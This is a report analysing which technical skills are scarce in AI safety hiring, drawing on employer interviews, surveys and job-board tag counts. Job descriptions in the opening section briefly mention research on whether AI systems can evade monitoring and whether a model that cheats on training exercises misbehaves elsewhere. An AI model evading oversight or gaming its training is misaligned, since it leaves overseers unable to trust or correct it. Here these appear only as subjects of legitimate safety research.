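# Which technical skills are scarcest in AI safety hiring

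## The jobs in question and what it means for a skill to be scarce

AI safety is the work of finding out how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, through misuse or their own behavior, and building ways to prevent it. Much of the technical work consists of experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. It needs people who design the experiments, people who write and run the software for them, and people who keep the models from being stolen. Organizations in the field often say they cannot find enough of these people, and that some skills are far harder to hire for than others. Testing these claims about a small, unusual labor market requires knowing what the jobs are and what would count as a shortage.

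### Who hires

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have their own safety teams. Anthropic, for example, has an Alignment Science team that runs experiments to understand how powerful models behave and how to steer them, and a Safeguards team that builds systems to catch misuse.

Independent nonprofits study the labs' models. METR, in Berkeley, is the best known of those that test the models. Its *Careers* page describes the work as measuring what AI systems can do on their own, studying whether they can evade monitoring, and publishing risk assessments.

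Governments have set up institutes for similar work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which says it is the largest, gets access to several labs' models before release and reports to British officials. It hires under civil service rules, which affect pay and vetting.

Academic groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, are the fourth kind of employer. Doctoral students do much of their research, so these groups fill many places through admissions rather than job advertisements and rarely appear in hiring data. A few start-ups also matter, mainly for hardware.

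### Six technical jobs

A research scientist mainly chooses the questions, designs the experiments and is responsible for the conclusions. A typical task is to design a test of whether a model that has learned to cheat on its training exercises also misbehaves elsewhere.

A research engineer builds the code and systems that experiments run on, and often designs the experiments too. Typically that means turning a script that tests one model into a pipeline that tests many quickly, with results a colleague can reproduce. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was hiring for a team that attacks AI safeguards to find their weak points. In its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* notice for that team, scientists lead on technical direction and engineers on execution.

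An ML infrastructure engineer maintains the software and clusters that researchers use to train, run and test machine-learning models. In Anthropic's *Machine Learning Infrastructure Engineer, Safeguards Research* (2026), the main task is to build the pipelines researchers use to train and score detectors, which check a model's internal activity for signs of harmful use. The engineer aims to shorten the time between an idea and a result, and builds in checks to make sure the result is correct. Anthropic also lists production work for a related job, such as making safety checks fast enough to run in real time.

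An evaluation engineer builds the tasks, environments and software used to test models. At METR, the day-to-day work of a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* includes connecting a new model to the software that lets it act as an agent, running it on the tasks, and reading the transcripts for bugs that would spoil the score. METR's *Task Development Engineer* writes the tasks, which means inventing problems that stay hard as models improve, checking that each is solvable and correctly specified, and helping to set a baseline to score against.

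A security engineer protects the lab's systems, especially its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) includes designing systems that issue and rotate the credentials people and programs use to access the training clusters. A more experimental Anthropic role, listed on a job board run by the venture capital firm Index Ventures, involves prototyping setups in which even the company's own researchers never touch the raw weights.

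Hardware engineers in AI safety work on securing AI chips or verifying how people use them. Verification is part of compute governance, the rules and technical tools for tracking or limiting the use of AI chips. A typical problem, from MATS's *Lucid Computing* page on a research placement at that start-up, is how to let an outsider confirm which model ran, and on what hardware, without exposing the model's weights. The start-up's opening for a hardware engineer also includes work on low-level software that proves a chip's identity and state, according to an AI-generated summary on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. People with the same background also work on security inside AI labs. OpenAI's *Hardware Platform Security Architect* helps design secure chips, and OpenAI looks for at least ten years of experience in hardware security or a related design field.

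The jobs don't fit these definitions neatly. When the UK AI Security Institute hired for its Model Transparency team in June 2026, its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* notice was open to people anywhere on the spectrum between the two roles. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* joins both in one title. METR (2026) went further and merged its inbound applications for several researcher roles into a single opening called "Member of Technical Staff", a title that doesn't show that METR mostly wanted execution and software engineering skills. Training programs such as MATS instead sort researchers by type, and job boards use their own tags.

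### Demand is not scarcity

Demand for a skill is the number of openings that require it. A skill is scarce when employers can't fill those openings even by raising pay and searching longer. If a lab opens forty posts for research engineers and fills them all in two months at its usual pay, demand is high but the skill isn't scarce. If a nonprofit opens one post for a chip-security engineer, raises the salary twice, and is still looking a year later, the skill is scarce, at least for that employer, even though demand is very low.

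Economists have a more formal version. Barnow, Trutko and Piatak (2013), in *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?*, define an occupational shortage as a sustained gap between the workers employers want and the workers willing to take the job at the prevailing pay and conditions, in a given place and time. Write *D(w)* for the number of workers employers want at wage *w*, and *S(w)* for the number who would accept it. At the going wage *w*₀ the shortage is

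*D*(*w*₀) − *S*(*w*₀),

which is positive whenever *w*₀ lies below the wage at which the two numbers meet. In principle, then, a big enough raise ends any shortage: some workers come forward and some employers give up.

Supply can take years to catch up with demand. Barnow and his co-authors give the example of physicians, whose training is so long that supply cannot rise quickly even when demand is obvious. Where supply responds this slowly, an employer that raises pay mostly takes people from other employers, which fills its own vacancies but leaves the field as short of people as before. Demand may also keep rising. Köllő, Nagy and Tóth describe an idea from Arrow and Capron, two economists who studied complaints about a lack of engineers in the 1950s, that continually rising demand itself creates a shortage. A fast-growing field could therefore have a shortage for a long time even if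 each vacancy is eventually filled.

The remedy for a shortage depends on its cause. *Tomorrow at Work*, a 2024 article on labor shortages in OECD countries, distinguishes temporary surges in demand, long-run changes in the size and make-up of the workforce, and mismatches of skill or location. Claims about AI safety hiring mostly concern surges and mismatches. Shortages from a surge may ease as demand falls or supply catches up, while mismatches call for retraining, relocation or a different kind of job.

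The word is also used more loosely, which causes a good deal of confusion in AI safety. People say that the world "needs" far more security engineers working on AI than it has. They may be right, but that is a judgment about what society should pay for. Barnow and his colleagues, again following Arrow and Capron, call this a "social demand shortage", and it can exist even when every advertised post is filled. A field funded partly by philanthropy and government is quite likely to have one, because nobody has to fund a post just because it would be useful.

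### Signs of scarcity, and how they mislead

No single measure can establish that a skill is scarce. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1999) warned that vacancies alone do not prove a shortage, since a healthy labor market always has some. Barnow and colleagues therefore look at what employers do. An employer who cannot hire would be expected to advertise more widely, pay more, train people, relax the requirements, or turn down work. In AI safety, this approach gives five main signs of scarcity: long vacancies, a pay premium, funded posts left empty, staff retrained from other teams, and relaxed job requirements.

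Long vacancies are the easiest sign of scarcity to see from outside, but they are easy to misread. Anthropic first published its security engineering listing on February 13, 2026, and it was still up in late August. Anthropic takes applications for it on a rolling basis with no deadline and may have hired several people through the same page, so the six-month listing doesn't show that it failed to fill the job. METR has kept a "General Expression of Interest" in its job feed since January 2023, but describes it as a roster that it reviews occasionally, not an opening for a particular job. UK AISI closes its notices on a fixed day, so a short listing there doesn't prove that anyone was hired.

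A pay premium is stronger evidence, but only if the comparison is fair, which it usually isn't. In February 2026 Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) listed a salary of £250,000 to £270,000. The AI Security Institute, hiring under a similar title in the same city, put most of its offers between £65,000 and £145,000. The difference reflects the employer far more than the rarity of the skill. Even the institute's lower pay includes a premium of sorts. At the level where it expected to fill its June post, about half the pay is a "technical allowance" on top of the base salary.

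A better comparison keeps the employer fixed and varies the skill. Anthropic's security post pays $405,000 to $485,000 and its infrastructure post pays $350,000 to $500,000. The security post has the higher minimum, but it also requires at least eight years of experience, so seniority may explain the gap. Changes in pay over time can also help identify shortages. METR's *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* post offered $250,000 to $450,000 in a December 2025 copy of the listing. By June 2026, the merged opening that replaced it offered about $286,000 to $503,000, with a note that METR might pay exceptional researchers much more. This rise of 12 to 14 percent in half a year is consistent with a shortage, but also with METR having more money or deciding to hire more senior people.

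The December advertisement also offered a $21,000 referral bonus. Barnow and his co-authors list such bonuses among the first things an employer that is struggling to hire would try, but a referral bonus may also just be cheaper than a recruiter.

Unfilled funded posts come closest to the definition, because the employer has the money to hire but hasn't found a worker. But few organizations publish both their budgeted and actual headcount, and posts also stay empty for reasons unrelated to skill. UK AISI must put recruits through vetting before appointing them, and METR wants its technical staff in a Berkeley office three to five days a week. Either rule can make an employer lose a qualified candidate.

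An employer that retrains staff from other teams has presumably failed to find the skill it wanted outside, or expects to fail, though it may just have changed its priorities. Its own people also have the advantage of already knowing its systems. If the retraining works in a few weeks, the skill was never very scarce, because many people were already close to having it.

The remaining sign of scarcity is a lowered hiring bar, and the wording of job advertisements is nearly useless for detecting it. METR, Anthropic and UK AISI all encourage people who do not meet every criterion to apply, and they do so for all sorts of posts. A lowered bar would show in who gets hired. A bar that stays high does not disprove a shortage either. Barnow and his co-authors point out that several professions with persistently tight labor markets have been raising their entry requirements. Many safety employers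 would probably rather leave a post unfilled than hire someone whose experiments they cannot trust, which is a defensible choice on a team of eight.

### Five hundred applicants for ten posts

Qualified people can be scarce even when many people apply. In an invented example, 500 people apply for 10 posts at one employer, but only 1 percent of them, or 5 people, are qualified. Even if all 5 accept offers, half the posts stay empty.

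The size of a shortage depends on what share of applicants are qualified. If an employer has *V* openings and *N* applicants, and a share *q* of them meet the bar, it falls short by *V* − *qN*. With 10 openings and 500 applicants, 5 of them qualified, the employer is 5 people short, and the shortage would end if *q* rose from 1 to 2 percent. Publicity alone may not help much. If a campaign brings in another 500 people and only 1 of them is qualified, the employer has 6 qualified candidates for 10 posts and twice as many applications to read. Because the employer sets the bar, it could also end the shortage, at least on paper, by lowering the standard until 10 of the original 500 pass.

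Imperfect screening makes this worse. Suppose the first test passes 4 of the 5 qualified applicants and, by mistake, 5 percent of the other 495. About 29 people reach the interviews, and only 4 of them are qualified. The interviewers will conclude that good people are almost impossible to find, even though the test rejected one of the five qualified applicants.

If four such employers advertise 10 posts each and the same 5 people apply to all of them, each employer reports 5 qualified applicants. Adding up the reports gives 20 applicants, but there are only 5 people for 40 openings. If one employer doubles its pay, it may get all 5 and will then truthfully say that it has little trouble hiring.

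### Why the answer depends on who is asked

In that example, the 500 applicants are competing for 10 posts and conclude that the field is full, while the hiring manager sees unfilled posts. Employers can also disagree about whether a skill is scarce, because a rich lab can outbid a government institute for the same people. Organizations that train or place candidates see the field's hiring up close, but they exist because of a shortage, so their claims about it deserve somewhat less weight.

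Employers' claims of a shortage also need to be checked against workers' accounts. Barnow and his colleagues interviewed unions and worker associations as well as employers, because workers sometimes respond to such claims by saying that employers won't use existing workers efficiently. Equitable Growth's *Is there a skilled labor shortage?* goes further, arguing that talk of a "skills gap" blames workers for hiring problems with other causes. AI safety has no union to represent workers' views, and surveys seldom focus on rejected applicants.

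Interviews and surveys come first because most of the claims began there. They record what employers believe. Counts of job advertisements measure demand but provide little evidence of scarcity, while job descriptions and hiring tests show what level of skill employers require. Staffing records of government institutes and independent evaluators can show which funded jobs went unfilled, and headcount estimates indicate how many people work in fields such as AI security. Data from training programs describe the applicants, whom employers' accounts mostly leave out. Historical records show which skills employers wanted in earlier years, and experiments with coding agents (AI systems that write and correct code with little human help) provide evidence about whether today's scarce skills will stay scarce.

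## What employers say in interviews and surveys

Since 2023, at least six surveys and rounds of interviews have asked leaders in or around AI safety which people they need most. None of the six ranks research engineers first. The nearest match is a type of researcher called an Iterator, which most kinds of organization told MATS they wanted most. Whether demand for Iterators counts as demand for strong research engineers depends on what an Iterator is.

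### The researcher most organizations wanted

MATS trains new researchers by pairing them with experienced ones for about ten weeks, so it needs to know whom employers will hire. In the winter and spring of 2024 it interviewed 31 people for half an hour to two hours each. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, May 2024) presents the findings. The anonymous interviewees included senior researchers and heads of organizations, as well as funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts.

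One of the report's three types of researcher is the Iterator, a strong experimenter who works in short cycles of running an experiment, reading the result and quickly deciding what to run next. Experienced Iterators predict how an experiment will turn out and know what they will run as soon as computing time becomes available. The report's main example of an Iterator is Ethan Perez of Anthropic.

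A Connector links theory to experiments and may start a new line of research. Connectors can usually run experiments too, but they choose them based on an original idea about how advanced AI works or could go wrong. Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, both known for founding research agendas, are examples.

An Amplifier knows enough to do research but is most useful managing people and projects, or communicating the work. Few people fit one type perfectly, and the types blur as researchers gain experience.

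The interviews produced this ranking:

| Organization | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Small technical safety organizations (under 10 staff) | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Growing technical safety organizations (10 to 30 staff) | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The labs had a long backlog of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators to clear it. One Connector had usually founded each small organization to pursue an idea, so it had little use for another. Organizations approaching about 20 people needed someone to manage the researchers. Academic groups, which are not in the table, also wanted Iterators most, though they valued Connectors more than labs and small organizations did.

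The last row is weaker evidence than the others because it comes from funders rather than employers. The funders said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on established research directions and fewer speculative new agendas. yams and colleagues inferred from this that the funders would prefer that independent researchers work like Iterators.

Drawing on the same interviews, yams and colleagues claim that nearly every job at a frontier lab requires very strong software development skills. The labs' codebases are so big that many developers would struggle to navigate them. Good code also has lasting benefits, because almost everything a lab does depends on software it wrote itself, and well-written software is easier to extend. An Iterator who wants to work at a lab therefore also has to be a strong engineer.

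In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman conducted a second round of interviews for MATS with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at labs, nonprofits, companies, think tanks and government bodies. Technical organizations still strongly preferred Iterators. MATS describes the report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, so it doesn't measure how strong that preference was.

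Interviewees in the second round described research judgment as perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. They meant the ability to spot promising directions, scope a project sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. They also described a gap in engineering skills. Candidates need to find their way around a large production codebase, understand existing infrastructure quickly, and coordinate with other teams. To address this, MATS proposed giving trainees a shared computing cluster and a large codebase, where they would submit changes and deal with the problems of many people working on the same software.

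Frontier labs distinguished research jobs, which test new safety ideas, from implementation jobs, which turn those ideas into production systems without making the model worse at other things. People can learn implementation work only inside a lab, and labs mostly fill those jobs from their own engineering staff. A shortage of people for one kind of job therefore doesn't imply a shortage for the other.

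### How far "Iterator" means "research engineer"

Iterators and research engineers overlap a good deal. Replying to a reader of the 2024 report, one of its authors called research engineer "a pretty Iterator-specced role", though with different technical requirements from a research scientist's. The report also recommends identifying Iterators much as a company would identify engineers. For example, if two candidates get the same score on CodeSignal, a standardized coding test, it rates the faster one as the better Iterator. Many Iterators had already proved themselves as fast, productive engineers in industry or academia.

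But small organizations ranked Iterators first and machine-learning engineers second, so the two terms must mean different things. The other examples of Iterators include Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, who are known for shaping a research field, not for building other people's systems. The same author who called research engineering an Iterator's job also guessed that some MATS trainees could become strong research engineers "down the line", after more experience. MATS was already selecting many of these trainees for their ability to run experiments, so he evidently thought the engineering job required something more.

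Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and oversaw the 2024 report, said in a January 2026 episode of *The Cognitive Revolution* podcast, "Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community", that being an Iterator was "not just engineering", because Iterators have strong research judgment and push experimental work forward. When the host suggested that they were essentially machine-learning engineers, Kidd corrected him, calling them "scientists and engineers".

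A research engineer who helps design experiments fits the Iterator description closely, but one who makes a training pipeline faster and leaves the choice of experiments to others fits it poorly, even though a lab may find that person just as hard to replace. The MATS interviews are good evidence that employers wanted people who combine experimental skill with judgment, but much weaker evidence that employers couldn't find people who can build the systems.

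The most direct statement in favor of research engineers came from a member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, in a comment on the 2024 report. The commenter thought the report understated how important research engineers were, and said one of the team's recent papers would have been impossible without engineers to solve some very hard problems. But the commenter also said the team's most important opening at the time was for a manager. The comment shows that engineers were essential to the work, but not that they were the hardest people to hire.

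### Different questions, different shortages

Outside MATS, engineers are even less prominent. In 2025, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, surveyed 38 people running organizations that work on making advanced AI go well. They asked whom the organizations planned to hire, how candidates could gain the right skills, and which qualities were hardest to find in applicants. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* lists four hard-to-find profiles:

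- people who could be great chiefs of staff, which mostly means being good at building an organization
- people with policy experience
- Mandarin speakers
- European citizens who know the AI safety field.

No engineers appear on the list. This doesn't show that engineers were easy to hire, because 80,000 Hours published no counts and didn't say how many of the 38 respondents ran technical organizations. Several of the training programs they recommended specialize in policy and governance, where Mandarin or a European passport is more obviously useful than on a machine-learning team. If most respondents worked on policy, the absence of engineers would reflect what their organizations do. The survey is still evidence against the claim that AI safety employers as a whole agree that research engineers are the main bottleneck.

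In an earlier survey, by contrast, respondents thought the field most needed more information security experts, ahead of machine-learning academics and promising doctoral students (Justen, Base and Li, 2023). The survey was sent to 54 AI safety experts before the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders in the effective altruism movement, which supports much AI safety work. Nineteen replied (35 percent). The governance specialists ranked security experts first, while the technical specialists ranked them level with doctoral students.

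This result came from a question about outreach, which asked whether respondents wanted more or less effort to interest various groups in AI safety, given how hard each group was to reach. The groups included security experts, current policymakers and academics in philosophy. A respondent could choose "much more" without having a security job to offer. One reader asked whether the organizations expected to hire ten such people or just wanted someone else to fund the work, and Justen and colleagues had no data that could answer this. Their sample was also small and came from people whom staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism already knew. The survey is a useful record of concern about security in 2023, before much of the field's recent growth, but it can't show that security posts were unfilled.

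The next year's survey was even less focused on AI safety hiring. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* asked 25 people attending the forum which skills would be most valuable to recruit across the whole effective altruism movement over five years. Leadership and strategy came first, at 6.8 on a scale of 1 to 7, and many technical skills scored lower. But the respondents thought only about 27 percent of the movement's resources should go to AI, with much of the rest going to global health and farmed animals, and most of the movement's causes have no use for a research engineer. A specialist skill that only some causes need will score badly in such a survey even if the employers who need it are desperate for it.

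### Skill type or seniority

The 2025 MATS interviews suggest that employers gave some of these answers simply because they lack experienced people of almost any technical type. Employers described their main bottleneck as a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls. Organizations that can't spare the supervision become extremely selective, hiring only people who can do useful work almost immediately with little help.

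This explains how a team can want many more Iterators and still turn most of them away. Suppose an organization has *s* supervisors, each able to look after *k* less experienced researchers, and *R* such researchers willing to join. The number it can put to good use is

min(*R*, *ks*),

that is, the smaller of the number available and the number it can supervise. With three supervisors who can each handle four people, it can use 12. If 30 good junior Iterators apply, 18 will be turned away, and recruiting another 30 won't change that. One more supervisor makes room for four. An applicant who needs no supervision escapes the limit, which is why this employer would say, truthfully, that it is desperate for experienced researchers.

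The numbers are invented, but people close to the interviews reasoned similarly. In the discussion of the 2024 report, one author recalled interviewees asking for roughly 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The author estimated that each manager lets an organization take on five to ten more Iterators. Iterators are by far the greatest need by headcount, but a manager may still be the most useful next hire because of the hiring that would then become possible. The Anthropic reader and the 2024 report could therefore both be right, even though they name different bottlenecks.

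BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, found a similar demand for independence outside research. Its staff spoke to more than ten hiring managers at organizations doing technical research, policy work and communications. According to *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, the hardest people to find were those who could own and lead a project and who cared deeply about the risks of AI. For an engineer, leading a project means being able to turn a vague request into a working system, design complex software well, and help a junior colleague who is stuck on a bug.

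The answer was the same for three quite different kinds of work, which suggests that independence matters more than any one skill, but the evidence is thin. BlueDot gives no date, exact sample or list of questions, and it built its profiles by combining answers from several organizations. All of them had fewer than 50 staff and paid less than big technology companies. A frontier lab with more money and more managers may have a different hiring problem.

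Seniority doesn't necessarily require many years of work. BlueDot says that a few impressive projects can substitute for years of professional experience. 80,000 Hours says people don't need a decade of experience to contribute, and several of its survey respondents thought that people with one to three years of relevant experience could get hired after a course or fellowship. But those respondents excluded technical AI research from that advice, so the survey doesn't contradict the other evidence that employers want experienced people for technical jobs.

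In the 2024 MATS interviews, labs wanted experienced Iterators most, but small organizations would take people with only some experience. yams and colleagues thought that even inexperienced Iterators could make strong contributions to teams with many experiments to run, while inexperienced Connectors contributed much less. The type of skill mattered less among experienced people, since most organizations with no interest in hiring a Connector would make an exception for one with a strong record of influential ideas.

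Employers may have become less willing to take juniors between the two rounds, but MATS interviewed a different mix of people the second time and did not systematically check how well the 2024 findings had held up. Teichman's impression was that labs still wanted Iterators but were increasingly looking for someone between an Iterator and a Connector, or at least for Iterators with exceptional research judgment. He connected this to the automation of routine research work.

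Rethink Priorities also asked respondents how much money would make up for leaving a typical post unfilled. The average was $1,450,000 for a senior post, more than five times the $272,222 for a junior one. That gap is large even if the exact figures are unreliable. Several respondents found the questions too difficult, and their answers varied by factors of a hundred or more. The figures measure how useful senior people are, which doesn't necessarily mean they are hard to find. They also come from the effective altruism movement in general, not from AI safety teams.

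No study properly separates seniority from skill type. An interviewer would have to ask the same employer about people with equal experience but different skills, such as a research engineer and a research scientist who have each worked independently for five years. If both were equally hard to hire, the shortage would be of experience. If the employer could find the scientist in a month but needed a year to find the engineer, engineering skill itself would be scarce. The interviews so far fit a shortage of experience somewhat better, but they don't rule out a shortage of particular skills.

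### A few sources, repeated often

Research engineers, or at least Iterators, may seem to come up everywhere partly because the same findings circulate widely. In April 2026 Weronika Zurek gathered the public posts and documents she could find on AI safety hiring from roughly the previous three years. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), she warns that her picture of the field relies heavily on a few people and organizations, above all MATS and Kidd. She also points out that many posts never define "research", so a reported need for researchers could include people who study law or policy.

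Kidd repeated the 2024 findings on The Cognitive Revolution, and again in February 2026 on the podcast Into AI Safety, where he called mentorship the main bottleneck. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* reports his view that research managers and executives are hard to find, and adds that other leaders say similar things. Much of the content of these four sources comes from the same MATS interviews and Kidd's own experience, so counting them separately exaggerates how many employers have independently named the same bottleneck.

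Kidd's summary also makes the sample sound more uniform than it was. It describes the 31 interviewees as leaders and hiring managers at the organizations then hiring, but the original report also lists funders, social scientists and policy experts. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) describes the respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey as hiring managers in its title but as people running organizations in its text. This difference matters because a founder may know what the organization lacks overall, but the manager who reads the applications knows better which candidates fail and why.

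All the organizations that collected this evidence have some interest in what it shows. MATS needs donors to pay for its training, and evidence of a shortage helps make the case. 80,000 Hours runs a job board and wrote up its survey for job hunters, and BlueDot's post ends by recommending its own course. MATS's finding that supervisors are scarce is somewhat more credible because it is awkward for a program whose graduates are mostly junior. But the same report also concludes that fellowships like MATS play a crucial role in helping employers judge candidates, which favors MATS.

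### What the interviews leave open

Some employers described needs for which they had no funded post. Small organizations in the 2024 interviews were generally short of money. One of the report's authors estimated that each research agenda could absorb more than 100 Iterators, but only if managers, and to a lesser extent funding, stopped being a constraint. In the 2025 round, some large organizations had the capacity to grow but couldn't get permission to add staff.

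In January 2026, Kidd described something closer to a real shortage. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that hiring managers tell MATS they have the money and a clear need, but that "people are not at our bar." If so, employers have funded jobs they can't fill. But Kidd was summarizing secondhand and didn't say which jobs the managers had in mind, what the bar was, how long they had been searching or whether they had tried offering more. He also said that fast-growing organizations ask whether a new person is worth the extra management time and could soon take on some management, so an excellent engineer with no wish to lead a team might not meet the bar.

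The rankings don't show how large any shortage is either. "Iterators first, Amplifiers second" could describe a lab that is desperate for both or one that has enough of both and slightly prefers the first. yams and colleagues don't say how many interviews each row of their ranking is based on, and with 31 interviews spread across many kinds of people, some rows may depend on only a handful. Anonymity probably made the interviewees more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from comparing what a lab said it needed with the people it later hired.

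Interviews with existing employers also miss the jobs that new organizations would create. One reader of the 2024 report compared asking employers how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An established organization already has one. The same bias could distort estimates of demand for engineers in either direction, since a new hardware laboratory might need many and a new theory group almost none.

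An employer can mistake a shortage of people it trusts for a shortage of skill. In the 2025 interviews, the strongest hiring signal was having worked with a candidate, or hearing a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. Employers learned little from ordinary academic references because, as one interviewee said, "every professor says their students are brilliant." They may therefore be unable to tell a capable engineer from a weak one when nobody they trust has worked with either. Some employers told MATS that even a three-month fellowship was too short to tell whether someone could work independently. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them try out four or five times as many candidates.

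## What counts of job advertisements show

Employers in the MATS interviews described the people they wanted, but the interviews did not include a count of jobs. The largest public count comes from the job board run by 80,000 Hours. In 2026 an analyst obtained the board's records of 3,654 AI safety and security postings from 540 organizations, covering March 13, 2023 to March 9, 2026, and counted how often 80,000 Hours had tagged them with each skill. Research was the most common skill overall, but information security was the most common at the frontier labs, which would have been hard to predict from the MATS interviews.

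### What the tags record

Staff at 80,000 Hours regularly check the vacancy pages of organizations they follow and pick out the jobs they consider most promising. 80,000 Hours says they normally spend less than a minute on each job when they already know the organization and the type of job. They give each posting one or a few tags for its main skills.

The research tag appears on 1,571 of the 3,654 postings (43 percent), policy on 890 (24.4 percent), software engineering on 758 (20.7 percent) and information security on 683 (18.7 percent). Operations and management are also common. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because many postings have two or three tags.

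For technical work, research leads software engineering by less than it does in these figures, because 414 of the research postings also have the policy tag. Without them, 1,157 research postings remain, or 32 percent of the total, which is still well ahead of software.

The tags are too broad to test most claims about technical hiring. No tag covers evaluation, ML infrastructure or hardware, so someone who builds tests for dangerous capabilities and someone who maintains a nonprofit's website both count as software engineers. Readers can therefore use the count to compare research, software and security, but not to tell which kind of software engineer employers want.

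Some entries aren't jobs. *Jobs*, a web page that appears to copy the board's feed from early 2026, includes a place on ARENA, a training course in London, tagged as software engineering, and an OpenAI grant program tagged as information security. Counting a course as demand for engineers is a mistake, because it adds to the supply. The analyst kept expressions of interest and possible volunteer posts in the data, believing there were few of them, but did not discuss courses or grants.

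### Labs, UK AISI and nonprofits

The mix of skills differs a good deal between types of employer:

| Tag | Frontier labs (645 postings) | UK AISI (215) | Nonprofits (440) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | 48.7% | not published | not published |
| Software engineering | 39.2% | 33.0% | not published |
| Research | 37.1% | 54.4% | 46.6% |
| Policy | 14.0% | 39.1% | 29.8% |
| Research and software engineering together | 17.2% | 20.9% | 9.8% |

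For nonprofits, the analyst published only the three most common tags, and the third was outreach, at 21 percent. Software engineering's share must therefore be between 10 and 21 percent, well below its share at the labs or UK AISI. But the category covers 53 organizations, many of which do policy or advocacy, so a low average doesn't mean a technical nonprofit such as METR needs few engineers.

Software engineering appears on a third of UK AISI's postings but on only 20 of the 171 from other public institutions. Counts of government demand for engineers largely reflect UK AISI's vacancies.

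The lab category covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. Anthropic published 253 of the category's 645 postings, but it doesn't account for the labs' high security share, since 45.5 percent of its postings had the security tag. The six companies published 314 security-tagged postings, nearly half of all such postings on the board. About 12 percent of other employers' postings had the tag.

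Labs advertise many security jobs because they have model weights to protect, but the 48.7 percent figure also depends heavily on which jobs 80,000 Hours leaves out. 80,000 Hours notes on its employers page that it lists "AI safety, policy & security roles only" for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The board therefore includes jobs for security engineers who protect the whole company but usually leaves out jobs for engineers who train its main models.

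Suppose a lab has 20 openings in safety research, 20 in security and 60 in general research and engineering. Security is 20 percent of its technical hiring. If a job board leaves out the 60 general jobs, security makes up 50 percent of the lab's listings there, though the lab's hiring plans haven't changed.

Research is a much smaller share of the labs' openings when everything they advertise is counted. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the companies' own careers pages in early March 2026. Research made up 12 percent of Anthropic's openings and 7 percent of OpenAI's, and sales and related work was the largest category at both. On the 80,000 Hours board, research appears on 39.1 percent of Anthropic's postings. The two counts use different categories and periods, but the gap is so wide that most of it probably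 comes from the board's selection of which jobs to list.

The job board's selection rules also changed while the data were accumulating. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) called on the nonprofit to stop advertising OpenAI's jobs. The board's manager replied that he had already limited them to security and direct safety work. The board had previously also listed OpenAI jobs less closely related to safety. A rise in the security share of OpenAI's listings after mid-2024 could therefore reflect 80,000 Hours' loss of confidence in the company rather than a change in whom OpenAI wanted to hire.

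*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, by the same analyst, cites the lab figure as evidence of "significant demand" for security skills. That is a fair reading, but the figure doesn't show that half of a lab's safety hires, or half of its unfilled jobs, are in security.

### How often employers want two skills together

The interviews suggested that employers wanted people who combine engineering with research. The tags offer a rough test, because they show how often two skills appear on the same posting. The raw number isn't enough, since two common tags will often coincide by chance. If *a* postings have one tag, *b* have another, and the two are unrelated, the expected number with both among *N* postings is

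*ab* / *N*.

For research and software engineering this is 1,571 × 758 / 3,654, or about 326. The actual number is 362, which is 1.11 times as many. The same calculation for the other pairs, and for the labs alone, gives:

| Pair of tags | Postings with both | Expected by chance | Ratio | Ratio at labs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and software engineering | 362 | 326 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Software engineering and information security | 231 | 142 | 1.63 | 1.05 |
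| Research and information security | 192 | 294 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

A first look at the job advertisements suggests three conclusions that need correcting: that software and security are positively associated, that research and security are negatively associated, and that research and software are almost unrelated.

The limit on tags lowers most of these ratios. Postings seem to have at most three tags, and there are about 6,013 tags, or 1.65 per posting. After each posting has its first tag, 2,359 tags are left. These create 2,359 pairs if each goes to a different posting, or about 3,540 if as many postings as possible get three tags. The chance formula, applied to every possible pair of tags, gives a total of about 4,230. The average ratio therefore has to fall between 0.56 and 0.84, below the formula's neutral value of 1.

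Against that range, 1.11 for research and software is a fairly strong link. The research tag appears on 48 percent of software engineering postings. Employers who advertise for software engineers in AI safety often want research ability too, which fits what they told MATS. The software tag appears on only 23 percent of research postings, but many of the rest are policy jobs.

The 0.65 for research and security falls inside the range, so it is unremarkable for the job board as a whole. The labs' figure of 0.45 is more informative. Of the labs' 314 security postings, 262 have no research tag. Most of the security people the labs advertise for probably do a separate job from researchers, and a training program for researchers wouldn't produce many of them.

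The strong link between software and security mostly disappears at the labs, where the ratio is 1.05. One reason is that the whole board includes many policy, outreach and operations jobs that rarely need either skill, which makes any two technical skills seem linked. This effect is weaker at the labs because far more of their postings are technical.

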